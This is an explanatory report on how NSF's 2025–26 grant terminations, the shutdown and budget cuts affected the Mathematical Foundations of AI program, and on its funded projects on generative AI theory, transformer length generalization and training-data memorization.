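NSF sped up its spending before the fiscal year ended on September 30. It committed about $8.17 billion to grants, fellowships and other awards, roughly the same as in 2024, according to an analysis by Science summarized by Briefly. But it made only about 8,650 new awards, compared with an average of 11,380 over the previous four years, according to AAU, an association of research universities. That is a drop of 24%. *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (Ross, 2026) found that NSF had not made so few new awards since 1985.

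NSF spent as much on fewer projects partly by paying more of each grant in advance. In 2025 it cut the number of new continuing grants, which it pays in instalments, from 2,600 to 1,100. It also paid future instalments early on some existing grants. An anonymous NSF employee told Science that this was meant to reduce the agency's future commitments in case the proposed budget cut went through.

Paying grants in full at the start protects researchers if NSF's budget later falls, but it lowers applicants' chances of winning one. Ross estimated that the full budgets of the new awards came to about $6 billion, more than 25% less than the year before. The slowdown continued into the next fiscal year. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by September 2026, the number of mathematics grants was running more than 30% below the 2021–24 average.

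### The autumn shutdown

The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not passed a budget. MFAI's second deadline, October 10, fell during the shutdown.

After the shutdown ended, NSF said it could not reopen a closed deadline or allow resubmission unless the program issued a revised solicitation or deadline notice, according to guidance reproduced by Brown University (2025). Applicants who had been unable to consult a program officer before submitting could now do so, but needed the officer's approval to change their proposals. The National Institutes of Health, by contrast, said it would reschedule all its October and November deadlines, according to Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's notice *Messaging from NIH and NSF since Government Reopened* (2025).

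There is no documented extension of MFAI's October 10 deadline. Without one, a team that missed it would have had to wait a year for the next round. Teams that applied on time joined a backlog at an agency that had far fewer staff and temporary funding only until January 30.

### The administration's reasons and the replies

NSF said it was terminating grants to ensure that taxpayers' money was spent "in the most efficient way possible", and that it could not fund awards outside its priorities, such as those on DEI, environmental justice and misinformation. The May 21 list partly supports this account, since two-thirds of the grants on it were in STEM education or the social sciences, where much of the research on participation takes place.

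Some researchers said they had lost grants that served the administration's priorities. Andrea Goforth and a colleague at Portland State University had almost $1 million for a program called Diverse Internships in Semiconductor Careers. Goforth told Zhang (2025), in *Researchers Scramble Following NSF Grant Cuts*, that the program's recruiting materials did not target particular groups and that its name had probably drawn attention to it. A researcher at George Mason University lost a grant for attracting students to quantum careers, and thought the cause was its discussion of underrepresented groups. These are the researchers' own explanations, but the cases show that grants on priority subjects could still be terminated.

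The efficiency argument has less support. NSF committed about as much in 2025 as in 2024, so the terminations redirected some of its spending without reducing the total. Teams also had to abandon projects that NSF had already partly paid for.

AERA and other scientific societies wrote to Congress on May 30, asking it to investigate changes that "may be at odds with existing statutory directives". A 2010 law requires NSF to support efforts to increase the participation of women and underrepresented groups in science. NSF replied to similar objections that it would continue programs required by law, as long as their projects did not favor or exclude people based on characteristics such as race or sex.

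NSF also said that it remained committed to funding all fields. Its budget request included money for every directorate but would have cut funding for mathematics by 75%. NSF explained in the request that it was working in a "constrained fiscal environment" and wanted to complement private research. The aim of complementing private research should have made pure mathematics relatively safe, since companies have little commercial reason to fund it.

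Raegan Higgins, president of the Association for Women in Mathematics, called the cut "severe" and said it would affect all of mathematics. NSF had cancelled funding for the association's research symposium four business days before it was to begin. The American Mathematical Society responded to the wider losses by offering $1 million in emergency grants, about 1% of the combined value of the revoked funding and the shortfall in new awards.

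The May figures support Higgins on how severe the shortfall was at the time, but they do not show how much of the shortfall lasted, because NSF made many awards later in the year and there is no matching year-end total for mathematics. Even a delay can do lasting harm if a department withdraws a job offer or a student leaves the field. John Meier, the society's chief executive, said some applicants for its emergency grants could not confirm that they had lost their funding because their NSF program officers were not replying.

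## MFAI from its first awards in 2025 to the end of its call in 2026

NSF's first MFAI grants, for at least three projects, began in August and September 2025, a few months after the mass terminations. The proposals were almost certainly all submitted for the October 2024 deadline, because the next one was not until October 10, 2025.

| Project | Universities | Amount | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical frontiers of generative AI | Washington ($600,000) and Wisconsin-Madison ($200,000) | $800,000 | August 2028 |
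| Logic and the theory of language models | Notre Dame | $760,000 | July 2028 |
| Memorization of training data | UCLA and Purdue | $1 million | September 2028 |

NSF gives each university in a joint project its own award, so these three projects account for five awards. The projects total $2.56 million, about 30% of the $8.5 million NSF had planned for the round, and are a fifth of the maximum of 15. At their average of about $853,000, the $8.5 million would pay for about ten projects, which is within the range NSF gave in its webinar.

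These are minimum figures, since NSF may have funded other MFAI projects. One possible example is an NSF grant of up to $475,000 to study how AI models represent data and why they make errors such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". That is below MFAI's $500,000 minimum, so it could only be an MFAI award if it were one university's share of a larger project. Auburn University's $1.5 million award, described in NSF's *Building a robust mathematical foundation for AI and integrated data science*, is a Research Training Group grant, which pays to train students and postdoctoral researchers, and not an MFAI grant.

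There is no documented award from the October 2025 deadline, and no documented termination of an MFAI grant.

### Explaining generative models

Zaid Harchaoui at Washington and Jelena Diakonikolas at Wisconsin lead the generative AI project. According to NSF's *Collaborative Research: MFAI: Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*, they aim to explain when and why the largest models work so well, and to overcome "the fundamental limits of brute-force scale".

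The researchers are particularly interested in how models handle situations for which they have no training data. For example, a model trained on English paired with French and English paired with German may be able to translate French into German, but its measured error on the familiar pairs does not guarantee similar accuracy on the new one. A theory would have to identify what the tasks must have in common for the skill to carry over, and how much accuracy the model loses when they have less in common. The team plans to draw on probability, statistics, information theory and variational analysis, a branch of mathematics concerned with optimization.

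NSF had already supported both universities' work on the subject through TRIPODS. There is no documented paper from the new grant yet.

### Logic and long inputs

David Chiang's project at Notre Dame is about what language models can and cannot compute. His team proposes a "Curry-Howard isomorphism for neural networks" in NSF's award summary, *MFAI: Logic and the Theory of Neural Language Models*. The original Curry–Howard isomorphism is a correspondence between proofs in logic and computer programs, which has let researchers apply results from one field to the other. Chiang's team wants to match the parts of a neural network with the parts of a logical formula in the same way.

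NSF also expects the project to produce new mathematics at the intersection of finite model theory and continuous logic. Finite model theory studies what a logical language can express about finite objects, such as a string of text. Continuous logic allows truth values between true and false.

According to the summary, the work matters in practice because a model can solve some tasks at small scales but is certain to fail at them at larger ones, and users who need safety guarantees have to know which tasks these are. For example, a developer might test a model on short documents and then sell it to people who have long ones.

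Chiang has co-written two 2026 papers on this problem, although it is unclear whether the MFAI grant paid for either. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) examines how long the training examples must be to guarantee that a transformer handles inputs of every length. It cites an earlier experiment in which models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones.

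To make the question precise, they used C-RASP, a small formal language whose programs work mainly by counting. At each position in a string, a program can count the earlier symbols that meet a condition and compare combinations of these counts with a fixed number. For example, to check that brackets are balanced and never more than four deep, it subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The difference must stay between 0 and 4 and end at 0. Earlier researchers had shown that C-RASP programs correspond, layer for layer, to an idealized kind of transformer.

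Yang and colleagues proved that there is no computable answer to their question for C-RASP programs with two or more layers, and so none for the matching transformers. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose someone had a method for computing a sufficient training length from the size of the program. Any two programs of that size which differ at all would then have to differ on some string within that length.
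2. A computer could therefore find out whether a program accepts any string at all. It would run the program on every string up to the computed length and see whether it rejected them all.
3. But a polynomial equation can be turned into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only when the numbers of its different letters solve the equation. For *x* + *y* = *z*, the program accepts strings in which the *z*'s are as numerous as the *x*'s and *y*'s together. Multiplication takes more work, but the authors found a way to do it.
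4. The computer could then decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this, so the method in step 1 cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a general method for certifying in advance that training up to a given length is enough. It does not mean that transformers fail on long inputs, and many handle them well. The proof already assumes that the learner has every example up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly, so better training methods would not get around the result.

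But Yang and colleagues proved that a sufficient length for the training strings can be computed for more realistic transformers, which store numbers with a fixed number of digits, as computers do. This length grows exponentially with the size of the program to be learned, and in the worst case at least one training string must be that long.

The number of training strings was an even bigger problem, because there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of length 1,000 using just two letters. In September 2026, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues greatly reduced this number in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* by considering only strings with a short compressed description, such as "*a*, repeated a million times". They proved that whenever two of these restricted programs differ, some string with a short description distinguishes them. The number of examples needed then grows exponentially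 with the size of the program, rather than as an exponential of an exponential, although the strings can still be extremely long.

This result may explain why, in experiments, transformers have trouble learning whether a string contains an even number of *a*'s, even when it never contains more than 50. The theory predicted that they could learn this limited version. Zetzsche and colleagues found that the shortest known programs for this task are large, so the number of examples their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the limit on the *a*'s. Checking only whether there are more than 50 *a*'s takes a much smaller program and far fewer examples. Transformers did much better on such counting tasks in the team's experiments. This fits the theory, but the guarantee gives only a sufficient number of examples, so the parity task may not need so many.

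Both papers are about precisely defined tasks on strings, and proving similar results for a model that summarizes legal contracts would take much more work. Still, they are the sort of result NSF asked for through MFAI, because they prove where one kind of guarantee is possible, where it is impossible, and what it requires.

### Memorized training data

Hayden Schaeffer, a mathematician at UCLA, leads the third project, with Abolfazl Hashemi and Kaushik Roy, electrical and computer engineers at Purdue. They are studying how and why AI models store and reproduce parts of their training data. A model that does this can reveal private information or copy protected work. It can also perform well on familiar examples and badly on new ones.

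Memorization is hard to measure. One direct test is to train a model twice, with and without a particular record, and compare how well each version reproduces it. Testing a million records this way would take a million extra training runs. NSF describes the project's first theme as developing measures that are practical to compute. The team hopes to use them for deduplication (removing repeated training examples) and machine unlearning (trying to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model).

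The researchers also want to work out what a model loses when it memorizes less. A hospital may have only one scan of a rare disease, and a model that does not memorize that scan may miss the next case. Real datasets often contain many such rare examples, so preventing all memorization could make a model more private but less accurate. The team will look for mathematical descriptions of this trade-off, then test its methods on several applications, including federated learning and models of human decisions.

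If the project succeeds, developers could measure memorization, one cause of unreliability, during training, before the model reaches users. A low memorization score would not prove that the model is safe, because it could still make other kinds of errors. The project has no documented paper yet.

### What the grants protect, and how NSF describes them

The Washington, Wisconsin and Notre Dame awards are standard grants, and NSF has committed their full amounts, so a smaller NSF budget in 2027 should not affect them.

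A standard grant offers much less protection against termination. Universities draw the money as they spend it, so NSF can cancel a grant and keep the unspent money. The MFAI teams avoided the spring terminations because they had not yet received their grants.

The abstract for the generative AI project has a patriotic tone. In Wisconsin's version, NSF's *Collaborative Research: MFAI: Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*, the research "will ensure that the US remains the global leader in AI". Washington's version is slightly more modest, saying the research "seeks to ensure" this. The 2024 MFAI call has no such tone or aim, and refers instead to "sustainable, socially responsible, and trustworthy AI".

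This is weak evidence. The memorization abstract is about privacy, copyright and trustworthiness, and the Notre Dame one mentions safety guarantees. NSF also left the older wording on its program page, *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)*, and it was still there in May 2026. The generative AI team's technical goals would fit the original call as they are.

The same page listed 12 contacts for applicants, seven of whom had been contacts in 2024. They still came from all four sponsoring directorates, with only one from the social sciences. Ordinary turnover, rather than the staff cuts, could explain all five new names in two years, because many program officers are rotators in temporary posts.

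### The budget in 2026

Congress cut NSF's budget by only 3% for fiscal year 2026, but the research directorates lost much more. In *IMHO*, Joel Widder (2026), a longtime advocate for NSF, compared how the agency divided its main research account in 2024 and 2026. He found that the account was $7.18 billion in both years, but the six older research directorates received $860 million less in 2026, a drop of 16%.

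About a third of that money went to the Technology, Innovation and Partnerships directorate, which NSF set up to help turn research into practical uses. Most of the rest went to cross-agency activities, support costs and polar programs. Funding for engineering fell by 17% and for the social sciences by 40%. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six did. The four that sponsor MFAI were among them, so they had less to spend even though Congress had mostly protected NSF as a whole.

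The administration also reportedly withheld $1.4 billion from NSF during 2026. It is unclear whether this affected MFAI.

In its fiscal year 2027 budget request, submitted in April 2026, NSF named AI and quantum information science as its two "Frontier Initiatives". That is good for AI research in general, but it doesn't reserve anything for theory. House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF, while Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase on November 12, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). NSF was meanwhile running on a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies until Congress passes a full budget. The resolution was due to expire on December 11, and funding levels and protections for science agencies were still unsettled, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations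 Bills*.

Widder (2026) argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that NSF's standing has collapsed in the executive branch, but that the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it". The Senate draft supports the claim about the committees, but the House cut is hard to reconcile with it. The broken 5% limit is a further problem for researchers, because a supportive committee can protect NSF's total budget without controlling how it is divided.

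### One call for most of mathematics

On August 17, 2026, NSF replaced most of its separate calls in mathematics with a single one, *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs (MPS MathSci)* (2026), or NSF 26-520. It covers 14 programs, from number theory to statistics, but not MFAI. NSF expects to spend $200 million on 400 to 600 awards, an average of about $333,000 to $500,000 each. Researchers can apply at any time, although each program has target dates.

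AI theorists can apply under the new call. Its Foundations program supports mathematical logic and its applications to AI and machine learning, so a project like Chiang's would fit well. Theorists could also apply to statistics or probability, or submit a proposal that spans several programs. Teams with a large problem could apply for a Focused Research Group grant.

But the new call doesn't replace MFAI. It comes from one directorate rather than four, and NSF doesn't ask applicants to include engineers or social scientists on their teams. The call has no separate funding for the theory of AI, so proposals in that area must compete with those in topology and every other subject. NSF encourages applicants to use AI to discover and check mathematics, which is the purpose of AIMing rather than MFAI.

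Grants are also less secure. NSF warns that awards may include "termination for convenience provisions", which would let it end a grant even if the researchers had done nothing wrong. When two proposals are otherwise equal, NSF may prefer the university with lower overhead rates. Both rules follow from a presidential order on federal grants.

### The last deadline

MFAI's last scheduled deadline passed on October 9, 2026. The government's grants website archived the call exactly 30 days later, on November 8, according to NSF's listing, *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)* (2024). The archiving looks routine. NSF had updated the listing a week before the deadline and still expected to spend $8.5 million, so there is no sign that it cancelled the final round.

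That update also kept the program's name. NSF had started writing "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in September because of Executive Order 14434, but the MFAI listing still used the old term on October 2.

MFAI has no documented successor. If NSF keeps to its six-month target, the October applicants will hear by about April 2027, and their grants would come from the 2027 budget.
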